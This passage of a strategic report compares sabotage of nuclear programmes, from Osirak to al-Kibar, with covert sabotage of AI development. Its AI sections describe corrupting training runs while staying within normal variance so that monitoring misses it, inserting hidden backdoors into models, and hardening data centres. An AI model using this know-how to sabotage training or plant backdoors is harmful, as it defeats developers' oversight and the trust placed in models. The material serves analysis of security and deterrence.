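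Iraq hid its nuclear weapons programme by remaining in the NPT while violating it. Jafar persuaded Saddam that leaving the treaty would look like a confession, so inspectors kept visiting the ruins of Osirak and confirming that Iraq had no working reactor there. Two years after the secret programme began, the CIA still could not identify a nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, though it noticed that Iraq was paying more attention to secrecy and physical security.

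Iraq was slower to disperse its programme. According to Reiter, the KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and scatter their plants, and to build walls that would blow out in an explosion but leave the frame standing for quick repair. Yet early research on EMIS and a second enrichment method continued at Tuwaitha, which Israel had just bombed. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* says that this "disconcerted many of the staff". One research group left for a new site near Baghdad only in August 1987, and inspectors thought it moved mostly because of a quarrel between Jafar and the group's leader. Later that year Iraq decided to build a duplicate of its first EMIS factory, at Tarmiya, in another town about 200 kilometres northwest of Baghdad. The second plant would have given real protection against a single raid, but Iraq had not equipped it when the Gulf War began.

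Despite its spending, Iraq never produced enough uranium for a bomb. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Tarmiya was at least a year behind schedule, and Albright says it could not have made its first 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium before 1992. A separate centrifuge project, which depended heavily on German experts, was a few years from production. That August the leadership ordered a crash programme to make one bomb from reactor fuel that was under international inspection. The crash programme was months behind schedule when American bombing stopped it in January 1991.

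### Did the raid delay an Iraqi bomb?

Those who consider the raid on Osirak a success point out that Iraq had no bomb in 1991. The former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak said the raid delayed Iraq's programme by up to 15 years. Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the best defender of this view, argues that the loss of Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, where it ran into problems it could not solve.

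Much depends on how much plutonium Osirak could have produced. The annual estimates below come from Reiter. The last column is a simple division, assuming that a bomb needs five kilograms (Reiter's figure for the most sophisticated design) and that nobody notices the plutonium going missing.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
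| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 2.4 months |

If Israel's estimate of Osirak's plutonium output was right, the reactor was Iraq's shortest path to a bomb and bombing it set Iraq back years, but if the CIA's was right, the reactor was closer to a side project. The CIA also thought that surrounding the core with uranium might raise output to ten kilograms, but that the French or the IAEA would probably have detected this.

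Reiter mainly argues that somebody would have noticed Iraq diverting plutonium from Osirak. Diverting enough for one bomb would have required moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. The reactor would also have used much more fuel than normal. French technicians were on site every day, and France could have stopped the project by withholding the next delivery. American documents described in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021) suggest that the Europeans building Osirak had already secretly contained the danger.

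*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also pushed it onto a harder and slower technical route. A decade later Iraq was nevertheless on the threshold of a nuclear weapon. The extra secrecy also slowed the work, according to a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which quotes Braut-Hegghammer's judgement that the most important effect was still the "transformation and intensification" of Iraq's efforts.

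Some of the testimony behind this view deserves caution, because men who spent years on an illegal bomb have an obvious reason to say that Israel drove them to it. Jafar told inspectors that the enrichment programme could not have gone ahead without the attack. The Institute for Public Accuracy's "Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility *Began* Weapons Program" quotes Imad Khadduri, another scientist in the programme, as saying that the bombing made him and his colleagues so angry that they became willing to work on a weapon, and that the raid "began" the weapons programme. Khadduri's claim is also hard to reconcile with Saddam's order of December 1979, and Reiter thinks it probably goes too far. The dates are better evidence, since Iraq had worked on enrichment only tentatively in the 1970s and then created a new organisation within three months of the raid.

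Reiter thinks inspectors would have prevented Iraq from turning inspected fuel into a bomb, but Iraq set out to do this in 1990. An intact Osirak might have given that crash programme plutonium as well. However, Iraq made the attempt only after invading Kuwait, and Reiter argues that unsolved problems in designing and building the weapon would have kept it from having a working bomb by 1991, with or without plutonium from Osirak.

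The disagreement is about what Saddam would have done if Israel had not attacked the reactor. The net-delay formula requires a finishing date for the undisturbed programme, and in June 1981 Iraq did not have one. Saddam wanted a bomb, but the reactor was poorly suited to making it. He might have started a secret programme later in the 1980s, in which case the raid brought it forward by a few years. Some of the programme's later growth also had other causes. In 1988 the war with Iran ended, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took over almost the entire programme, and Iraq, by its own account, formally decided to build nuclear weapons. The raid very probably explains the programme's early start and secrecy, but it explains less of its growth to 7,000 staff.

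### Vemork, Egypt, Syria and North Korea

Germany's wartime reactor research depended on heavy water, a rare form of water that slows the neutrons in a reactor so that natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction. Germany's only source was a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. British commandos failed to reach the plant in 1942, but Norwegian saboteurs blew up its heavy-water cells in February 1943. The operation was covert, but because they were at war, the Germans could easily infer which side was responsible. They repaired the plant within months. American bombers attacked it openly in November, setting production back by a few more months, according to Fuhrmann. In 1944 the Germans tried to move the heavy water and related equipment out of Norway, and saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. Germany did not expand its programme in response. It had little reason to, since its army had concluded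 by 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war.

Egypt's rocket programme of the early 1960s is the clearest case of a programme fading after covert attacks, though the attacks were only one cause. The programme relied on West German engineers, and Israel ran a covert campaign against them in 1962 and 1963. Heinz Krug, one of the programme's main suppliers, disappeared from Munich, a letter bomb maimed a leading engineer's secretary, and another parcel killed five workers at an Egyptian factory. The campaign became public in March 1963, when Swiss police arrested two Israeli agents for threatening an engineer's daughter. Over the next few years most of the Germans went home, and Egypt never put the rockets into service. Fear must have played some part in the engineers' departure, but so did the well-paid jobs that West Germany offered them after the scandal. The rockets had also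 never had a working guidance system.

In September 2007, Israel bombed an unfinished reactor that North Korea had helped to build at al-Kibar in Syria. This report counts bombing raids as open attacks, but Israel did not admit to this one until 2018, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. Syria cleared the site, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. Syria had little chance of starting again. The Israeli analyst Shapir said that a Syrian bomb would have needed "decades of work by thousands of technicians that Syria doesn't have", according to +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi*.

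The North Korean case may not involve any successful sabotage. In March 2017 the *New York Times* reported that President Barack Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile tests three years earlier, and that the medium-range Musudan missile had since failed in most of its launches. Several missile specialists doubted that the attacks had caused the failures. The Musudan used a difficult engine derived from an old Soviet submarine missile, new missiles often fail, and other North Korean missiles flew well in the same period. North Korea switched to a different engine and tested missiles of intercontinental range in July and November 2017. Any sabotage may have hastened this switch to a better design, but North Korea could also have made it as an ordinary engineering response to failed tests.

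### The statistical studies

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) asked which nuclear programmes attract attacks. They collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear sites of a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking if they had a history of violent conflict with the target, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two had conflicting foreign-policy interests. The prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and fear of international condemnation did not seem to influence them.

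The finding about condemnation is hard to reconcile with some individual cases. Fuhrmann himself reports that India gave up plans to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because officials feared that "the international community would condemn us". President George W. Bush gave a similar reason for refusing to bomb the Syrian reactor. Perhaps such fears change a few decisions, but too few to affect the averages.

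A second study by the same two political scientists covered the consequences of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks caused modest delays to the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective because bombers missed the important sites or did not know where they were. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012), which summarises both studies, explains that attacks on Iraq and Syria were easier because each country had concentrated its facilities in one place. An attack could also frighten off suppliers, as when France declined to help Iraq again after 1981.

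These results rest on very few independent cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Osirak and al-Kibar, and historians still dispute whether the attack on Osirak delayed Iraq's programme. Many of the wartime attacks hit the same few places. Apart from the raids at Vemork, the data cover almost no covert sabotage, because Fuhrmann and Kreps studied the use of force against facilities, not faulty parts, computer worms or the murder of scientists.

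The second study also found that attacks caused delay when they came well before a nuclear threat was imminent. This is compatible with the net-delay formula, which gives only the speed-up a target would need to recover the lost time. A target with years of work left needs only a small speed-up, but a young programme with one reactor, a foreign supplier and a few trained people may have no means of achieving it. A mature programme has less time to catch up but far more capacity.

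Braut-Hegghammer similarly suggests in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, that an attack may make a bomb seem too expensive to a state with minimal nuclear infrastructure. A state that can already produce its own bomb material may instead speed up, because it has invested heavily and powerful people have an interest in rebuilding. For a state that is still building up its technology, either outcome is possible. Iraq does not fit this pattern well. A few months before the raid, the CIA judged that Iraq's programme was still rudimentary, yet Iraq spent heavily on starting again.

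### Programmes that attackers choose and sabotage that nobody sees

States attack the programmes that frighten them most, and these often belong to governments that would have pressed on anyway. Attacks therefore seem to provoke growth even if they have no effect.

Suppose there are 20 programmes, half run by determined governments and half by lukewarm ones. Determined governments expand their programmes 80 percent of the time and lukewarm ones 20 percent of the time, whether or not anybody attacks them. Rivals attack eight of the determined governments and two of the lukewarm ones. On average, 68 percent of the attacked programmes will expand, compared with 32 percent of the others. Somebody who compared the two groups would conclude that attacks more than double the chance of expansion, although in this example they have no effect on it.

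Real attackers also consider whether an attack would work, which creates the opposite bias. Fuhrmann notes that the Iraqi and Syrian programmes each depended on a single site. If attackers prefer such fragile targets, programmes will often stop after an attack, and the attack will get credit for a failure that was likely anyway. A fair test needs programmes that somebody seriously considered attacking but then spared. The United States considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s, and India considered attacking Pakistan's several times in the 1980s. Both programmes produced nuclear weapons without a raid to motivate them.

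Covert sabotage is also hard to evaluate because the best operations leave no record. If a project dies after a series of bad parts and failed tests, historians may blame incompetence. Suppose that five of ten covert operations stop the programme and five fail, but the public learns of only one success and four failures. Sabotage will seem to work 20 percent of the time when the true figure is 50 percent. Attackers do sometimes leak their successes, so the real distortion may be smaller, but nobody can measure it. The record also omits governments that never start a programme for fear of attack. After the American bombing of Iran, the strategist Matthew Kroenig argued that leaders everywhere would now have to consider the risk of attack, according to The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem*.

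### What an attacked government has to decide

An attack gives the target reasons both to continue and to stop. Saddam concluded that he needed a deterrent, that a reactor visible from the air was not safe, and that inspections would not protect it. But an attack also destroys expensive equipment, scares suppliers, and shows that the attacker can reach the programme and may do more damage next time.

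A small calculation shows how the same attack can end one programme and drive another underground. Let B be the value that the government puts on the weapon, p the chance that it finishes before somebody stops it, and C the remaining cost. Continuing is worthwhile if

pB − C > 0

The government can work openly, work in secret or stop. In this invented example, open work costs 5. Its chance of success is 0.8 before the attack and 0.3 afterwards, because everybody now knows that visible sites are vulnerable. Secret work costs 8, since it needs tunnels, cover stories and home-made parts. Its chance of success is 0.7 both before and after the attack.

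| Choice | Before the attack (B = 10) | After the attack, if B is still 10 | After the attack, if B rises to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work openly | 3 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Work in secret | −1 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the attack, the government works openly. Afterwards, it stops if it values the weapon no more than before, but continues in secret if the attack convinces it that it needs the weapon much more. To continue, it must value the weapon at more than about 11.4, which is the cost of secret work divided by its chance of success. Money and suppliers also affect the decision. If losing a foreign supplier raised the cost of secret work to 11, even a government that valued the weapon at 15 would give up.

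Secrecy also changes the attacker's decision. Suppose the attacker would lose L if a rival got the bomb and K if it launched a strike, and believes with probability q that the rival has a weapons programme. A strike that is sure to work is worthwhile when qL is greater than K. When arming is easy to see, the threat of a strike may be enough to deter it, because a government that starts a programme can expect to lose it. The threat is weaker if a programme can easily be hidden, and the attacker may bomb a country that has no programme or leave alone one that does. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), and separately Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, have built formal theories of preventive war around this problem.

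Iraq used deception to lower q. With Osirak in ruins and inspectors still visiting, outsiders thought the danger had passed. Braut-Hegghammer warns in the Belfer Center brief that attacks can create such a "false sense of security". Expelling inspectors after an attack hides a government's sites, but it can raise q by giving enemies reason to assume the worst. Iraq avoided this by appearing to cooperate.

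Attacks can change who has influence inside the target. Security officials gain an argument for bigger budgets and tighter control, though vetting and arrests can drive away the scientists the programme needs. Saddam had jailed Jafar for complaining, but after the raid he needed him enough to put him in charge. A damaged programme can also still be useful in negotiations. According to the brief, Iran, Iraq and Libya each approached the United States with offers to trade their nuclear capabilities for better relations. A government that plans to do this may rebuild to have something to trade.

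### Testing four conditions

Four things may have determined whether a target expanded its programme after sabotage: how badly it wanted the weapon beforehand, whether it had spare resources, how much it depended on foreign suppliers or staff, and whether the attacker admitted responsibility. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Case | Motive before the attack | Spare resources | Foreign dependence | Acknowledged by the attacker | Result |
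|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, sabotage of 1979–80 | Strong, badly organised | Considerable | High | No | Carried on, no clear growth |
| Iraq, bombing of 1981 | Strong, badly organised | Oil money, strained by war | High for reactors, lower for EMIS | Yes | Grew in secret |
| Germany, Vemork | Weak | Few | One plant in occupied Norway | Openly bombed in wartime | Repaired, then moved out |
| Egypt, 1962–63 | Strong | Few | Very high | No | Faded |
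| Syria, 2007 | Strong | Few | High | Not until 2018 | Stopped |
| North Korea, from 2014 (sabotage disputed) | Very strong | Few, but missiles came first | Fairly low | No | Carried on and advanced |

A strong motive seems necessary for a programme to grow after an attack, but not sufficient. Germany had the weakest motive and did little more than repair the damage. Egypt and Syria wanted their weapons enough to run secret or politically damaging projects, yet neither recovered. Evidence of motive also has to come from something other than the response, since otherwise every government that rebuilds would count as determined. Saddam's statements before the raid provide such evidence for Iraq, but the only evidence for Syria is the reactor itself.

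Spare resources explain less than one might expect. Iraq launched its secret programme while fighting a ruinous war, and North Korea is one of the poorest countries to have built long-range missiles. A dictator's decision to put the programme ahead of other spending mattered more. Wealth probably determines how quickly a programme can grow after that decision. Iraq set up research teams in 1981 but did not get a production plant under way until 1987.

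Dependence on foreign suppliers best fits the pattern of which programmes grew and which stopped. The Egyptian project faded as its German engineers left, and Syria could not replace a reactor that it had needed North Korea to build. North Korea, by contrast, could design a new missile itself. Iraq's programme grew even though France had supplied its reactor, because after failing to buy a second one, Iraq chose the enrichment method that it could best develop at home. It never became fully independent, since a Yugoslav company built its first EMIS factory and German experts kept its centrifuge project going. Iran, which made its own centrifuges, also recovered. A target is therefore more likely to recover if it has another route that does not need the lost supplier, even a slow and expensive one.

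Acknowledgement is the hardest condition to test. Under Saddam Hussein, Iraq carried on as before after covert sabotage but transformed its programme after an acknowledged bombing. This suggests that acknowledgement matters, but unlike the sabotage, the bombing also destroyed the Osirak reactor and led to the loss of Iraq's French supplier. Saddam might have reacted the same way if a hidden bomb had wrecked Osirak and nobody had claimed it. After Israel bombed Syria, both governments kept quiet, which spared President Bashar al-Assad from having to choose between retaliating and looking weak. But Syria lacked the people to rebuild anyway, so its restraint may have had nothing to do with Israel's silence.

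## How an AI project could harden itself after sabotage

Iraq had to switch to a different technology after the 1981 raid, and Syria never replaced its reactor. An AI developer can recover its finished work more easily by going back to a sound checkpoint, but it cannot back up its chips, power lines or engineers.

### What a saboteur could damage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect covert sabotage to come from insiders who tamper with a model or its training data, and from hackers who quietly degrade training so that the finished model underperforms. If that failed, a rival might attack cooling or power, which would be harder to hide. The table is a rough guide to how a developer would notice and recover from each kind of damage.

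| Target | First sign | Recovery | What could slow recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code and data | The model learns less than expected, or there is no sign at all | Correct the fault and resume from a checkpoint saved before it | Finding out when the damage began |
| Chips | More faults and restarts | Replace the bad chips | Short supply |
| Power and cooling | The machines stop | Repair the site or move the work | Lack of spare capacity elsewhere |
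| Staff | Odd entries in access records, or people leaving | Restrict access, vet and recruit | Few people have the skills |

### Noticing that something is wrong

During training, software repeatedly measures a model's prediction error on data it has not seen. The error normally falls along a fairly smooth curve, which developers can estimate in advance from smaller runs. If the error jumps or stalls, developers know to look for a fault.

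*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes from this that corrupting a training run would only delay the developer. Developers track performance so closely that they would plausibly notice interference long before the run ended. They could then restart or go back to the last good version. Abecassis allows that they might not notice at once, but even then they would at most lose some progress.

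Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident that developers would notice. Training runs vary even without interference, and their results are hard to predict, so sabotage can look like an ordinary bug. Stuxnet was hard to notice at Natanz for a similar reason, because the centrifuges kept breaking anyway.

Only a limited amount of general damage can hide in this way, because corruption that makes a model much worse at what the developer measures will show up in the measurements. Suppose normal variation between runs can mask a shortfall worth 5 percent of the training time. A saboteur who stays within that margin on a four-month run delays the developer by about six days. The harm could be greater if researchers blame a good idea for the poor result and abandon it. Even so, an attacker who wants a delay of many months would probably have to do damage that shows up in the measurements.

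### Going back to a good copy

How much work a fault destroys depends on how often the developer saves. Let τ be the time between checkpoints, δ the time it takes to save one, M the average time between faults, and R the time needed to restart. Saving takes up δ/τ of the run. Each fault destroys half an interval's work on average, and the restart adds R, so:

Share of time lost ≈ δ/τ + τ/(2M) + R/M

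The best interval between saves balances the time spent saving against the work lost when a fault occurs. It is √(2δM), where δ is the time a save takes and M is the average time between faults. With invented figures of one minute to save, ten minutes to restart and a fault every 200 minutes, the developer should save every 20 minutes and would lose about 15 percent of its time. If sabotage made faults four times as frequent, it should save every ten minutes and would lose about 40 percent. A training run that would have taken three months would then take a little over four. Engineers would almost certainly notice a fourfold rise in faults, though, and could start replacing chips within days if they had spares.

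Slow corruption is harder to undo because the developer has to work out when it began. If the developer has a test that distinguishes sound checkpoints from corrupted ones, they can find the first corrupted checkpoint by testing the middle one, discarding the half that cannot contain it, and repeating. Six tests are enough for 60 daily checkpoints. Without such a test, the developer has to go back to the earliest date on which the saboteur could have had access, which may mean starting again.

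Abecassis makes a similar argument about damage to hardware. He writes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips vary in type and belong to different organisations, and operators who noticed an attack could turn off the power before it spread. Iran limited the damage at Natanz in a similar way, by switching off cascades. But his point about variety applies better to a country's whole AI industry than to a single large training run, which usually uses thousands of identical chips at one site.

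### A model that its owner cannot trust

The argument that sabotage only delays a project assumes that the developer eventually finds the fault. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* raises the possibility that a rival could insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances, which the developer might never find. Either a backdoor or the mere claim to have inserted one might prevent a government from trusting its own models with sensitive work. Ordinary measurements would not help much, since a model with a backdoor can perform perfectly well on everything the developer thinks to test.

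Suppose that a government would gain V by giving a sound model some military task, and would lose H if the model turned out to be compromised. If p is the probability of a backdoor, using the model is worthwhile when (1 − p)V is greater than pH, or:

p < V/(V + H)

If the possible loss is 99 times the possible gain, the government should refuse to use the model once it thinks there is more than a 1 percent chance of a backdoor. A threat could be enough to reach that level even if few people believe it. The attacker therefore has an unusual reason to admit sabotage, or to invent it, though every announcement also gives the target a reason to look harder.

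Even a government with good engineers may struggle to tell sabotage from error. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon observes that when a military system misbehaves, its owner may not know whether an enemy or its own mistake is responsible. He thinks these doubts could discourage both sides from starting a war, because neither could be sure its plans would work.

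A developer that loses all confidence in a model can train it again in weeks or months, but the new model will have the same flaw if the developer reuses the data or code that introduced it. The suspect model could still be useful for tasks whose results people can check. Hidden flaws therefore do the most harm to a government that wants to rely on a model quickly and without checking its work, as a bid for military dominance might require.

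### An intern at ByteDance

According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, alleges that an intern tampered with its model training in June and July 2024. The intern, who worked on an advertising technology team, allegedly altered code because he was unhappy with how the company had allocated resources. Nobody has suggested that a state was involved, so the case is not covert sabotage in the sense used here.

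ByteDance dismissed the intern in August. It said nothing publicly until October, when posts on Chinese social media alleged that he had disrupted more than 8,000 advanced chips and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. The company then confirmed the dismissal and called those figures "seriously exaggerated", according to Rogelberg (2024) in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern*. Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the company also said its commercial projects and large language models were unaffected.

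ByteDance had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but its later demands are consistent with its denial. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that it sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), a small fraction of the rumoured loss. ByteDance also wanted a public apology.

Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* relays a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the company's engineers struggled to find the source of the disruption. The account is second-hand, but it fits the dates, since at least some weeks passed between the first alleged tampering and the dismissal. If it is correct, a large AI company with a strong incentive to keep its machines running took weeks to trace interference by one junior employee, and a trained agent might have gone undetected for longer.

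ByteDance's known response was to dismiss the intern, tell his university and industry associations, and go to court. Press accounts of its statements mention no changes to its computer systems or to what interns could access. It may well have made such changes without disclosing them, since a company would not want to describe its new defences.

If ByteDance is right about the motive, a background check would not have helped, because the grievance arose after he had joined. Limits on what one person can change, and records of who changed what, would have been more useful. Strict vetting can also leave a project short of staff in a field with few experts. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a large share of the top researchers in an American government project would necessarily be Chinese nationals. Excluding them all to keep out spies might slow the project more than the spies would.

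### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

The clearest evidence about physical damage comes from an open attack. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services. Debris from another strike damaged a third centre, in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by RUSI, a London defence institute. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

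AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). It expected recovery to be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

On 15 September AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, which are groups of data centres meant to fail independently of one another. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that its Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) describes permanent losses of customer data in both countries. Most customers had nevertheless resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. AWS was replacing the damaged equipment and promised an update in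 the coming months.

In the net-delay formula, customers with a copy elsewhere lost little finished work (L), while those whose only copy was in the affected building lost all of it. The stoppage (d) at the site lasted more than six months, but customers that could move did not have to wait for repairs.

An AI developer could protect its checkpoints in the same way, but moving a training run would be much harder. The Gulf sites served banks, businesses and consumers, and Amazon could shift their work to other regions. A developer that needs a hundred thousand advanced chips at once would have to find idle ones or take them from another project. An executive at an AWS partner told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity is. How long a large training run stopped would therefore depend mainly on whether the developer had chips in reserve.

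The attack also affected plans for AI infrastructure. The UAE is building a 5-gigawatt AI data-centre project, one of the largest outside the United States, and OpenAI has announced that it will use one gigawatt. In September 2026, six unnamed people told Reuters that the government was quietly revising the design because of the war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The original plan was for a single ten-square-mile campus near Abu Dhabi. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, says that a network of smaller, hardened sites will replace it, and that Iran had named the project as a target. The government is considering putting some infrastructure underground, according to Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*.

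This closely resembles Iran's reaction to the explosions at Natanz and Karaj. The UAE has not abandoned the project, and its first response was to make it harder to hit. But these are plans described by anonymous sources, and Iran's example suggests that construction could take much longer than announcing it.

### What strong protection costs

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, proposed five security levels for AI developers. Developers at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and those at level 2 can stop most opportunistic professionals. Level 3 should defeat criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should defeat the routine operations of the most capable states, and level 5 should defeat most of their top-priority operations. RAND thought level 5 was out of reach at the time, and that developers would probably need help from national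 security agencies to achieve it.

RAND designed the levels to prevent theft, and the same measures do not always prevent sabotage. A thief has to get a very large file out of the building, so a developer can slow him down by restricting what leaves its network, but this does not stop somebody who only wants to alter the file. RAND also advised developers to keep a model's weights on a small number of closely guarded systems, because every additional copy could be stolen. However, a developer needs additional copies to recover from sabotage. It can partly resolve this conflict by encrypting its backups and keeping them offline, although this makes restarts slower.

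Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025 that security at most laboratories was "remarkably lax" against a well-resourced state. They have an interest in saying so, since MAIM depends on projects being easy to sabotage, but the ByteDance case also suggests lax security. Laboratories disclose little about their defences, so outsiders can judge how well buildings are protected more easily than they can judge software. In 2026 commercial data centres in the Gulf could not withstand drones, and the UAE's reported redesign suggests that its government did not consider the standard layout safe.

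Simple physical protection is cheap by industry standards. Perimeter walls and server shielding would add about 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a data centre, according to a security company's estimate in The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. For a $30 billion project, that is $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion. The company sells blast-proof panels, so it has a reason to understate the cost. Such measures might stop fragments and some drones, but not a large missile.

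To protect a data centre against missiles, a project would have to build it deep underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. If an ordinary one takes 18 months, the buried version would take 4.5 to 7.5 years. It would also be hard to cool and to enlarge later. Saboteurs could interfere during construction, and disloyal staff could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues argue against hardening, but the slow progress at Pickaxe Mountain makes a delay of several years believable, and AI could advance a lot in that time.

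Hardening can also slow a project that never moves underground. Suppose a developer has 12 months of work left and new security rules reduce its pace by a tenth. It will finish about 1.3 months late even if nobody attacks. If sabotage would delay it by six months without the rules but only one month with them, the rules save time on average when the chance of sabotage is above about 27 percent. A developer that has never been attacked may think the chance is much lower. After one attack it will probably raise its estimate, which helps explain why targets tend to harden afterwards.

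### The case for staying vulnerable

MAIM stops working if a project becomes too well protected to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend formal understandings that neither side will fortify its large data centres. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's attack.

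The paper calls fortification prohibitively expensive and unwise, but still asks states to renounce it because even a rumour of fortification could convince a rival that somebody was preparing to gamble. It also favours remote sites away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a government that insisted on racing ahead would have to spend heavily on protection even if no attack came, leaving less for research. If it hardened its project while refusing to negotiate or allow inspection, they write, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. They warn that a secretive and heavily hardened race would invite panic.

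Hardening takes time, as the 1.3 months in the example above suggest, though a government that believed it could win control of superintelligence would surely accept the delay. The claim about intentions depends on how many harmless projects would also harden. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a project is a bid for dominance, and that 90 percent of such projects harden. If only 10 percent of ordinary projects harden, seeing new defences should raise the rival's estimate to 69 percent. If 70 percent of ordinary projects harden, the estimate should rise only to 24 percent. Companies now have good reasons to protect themselves from thieves, angry employees and drones, so better passwords, backups and blast walls are very weak evidence of a bid for dominance. A supercomputer under a mountain is more alarming, because few commercial threats would justify the expense.

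MAIM also requires some hardening. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep powerful models out of the hands of terrorists, which means better information security. A developer would then have to be secure enough to keep out criminals but open enough for foreign intelligence services to watch and, if necessary, disrupt its work. It would have to stop at RAND's level 3 or 4. That would be hard to sustain, especially if criminals acquire tools that only states once had.

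### Protection as a way to discourage attack

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, treats hardening much more favourably in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He describes three ways to dissuade a state from attacking a rival's AI project. A government can protect the project so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the rival so that leaving the project alone looks acceptable. Protection includes intercepting attacks, hiding or misrepresenting the target, strengthening it, and building in spare capacity. (Mueller also includes striking the attacker's weapons first, with the obvious risk of starting a war.)

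Retaliation is a weak answer to covert sabotage because the attacker may expect never to be identified. A threat to damage the attacker's own AI projects may also fail if the attacker is already losing the race. Mueller compares such an attacker to a chess player who gladly gives up a rook for a queen. Protection works even if the attacker is never identified, but the government pays most of the cost in advance, and an enemy can look for whatever the government has left unprotected.

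Mueller adds that protection discourages an attack only if attacking costs something. Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds, B the attacker's gain from success, c the cost of trying, q the chance that the target identifies the attacker, and R the harm from retaliation. An attack is worthwhile when:

pB > c + qR

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 100 and hardening lowers p from 0.6 to 0.2, so the attacker's expected gain falls from 60 to 20. A missile strike that costs 30 is then no longer worthwhile, but an untraceable cyberattack that costs 1 still is. If the target has an even chance of identifying the attacker and would then do harm worth 50, the expected cost of the cyberattack rises to 26, and it too stops being worthwhile. The ability to trace an intrusion may therefore do as much to prevent the next one as hardening does. Mueller thinks this ability is worth having under any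 strategy, whereas protection and reassurance can conflict: "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure."

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a national policy based on resilience. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it while remaining able to respond. The strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Its aim is to avoid disaster whatever the outcome of the AI race, rather than to win the race or slow it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also offers resilience, combined with mutual restraint, as an alternative to threats of preventive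 war.

Mueller argues that most measures to protect an AI industry add little offensive power, so they should not frighten anybody much. That is convincing if rivals fear an ordinary attack by the protected country. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, think that rivals will fear what the project produces. If they are right, protecting the project is no more reassuring than protecting a missile factory. Either view could be correct about a particular project, and a rival may not know which one applies.

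Delaney shows that the practical advice depends entirely on this judgement. He divides MAIM into three claims: that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, that it would respond with sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and that the United States would then back down. He gives them probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming that the previous claims hold, for a combined probability of about 25 percent. His reasoning applies equally with the countries reversed.

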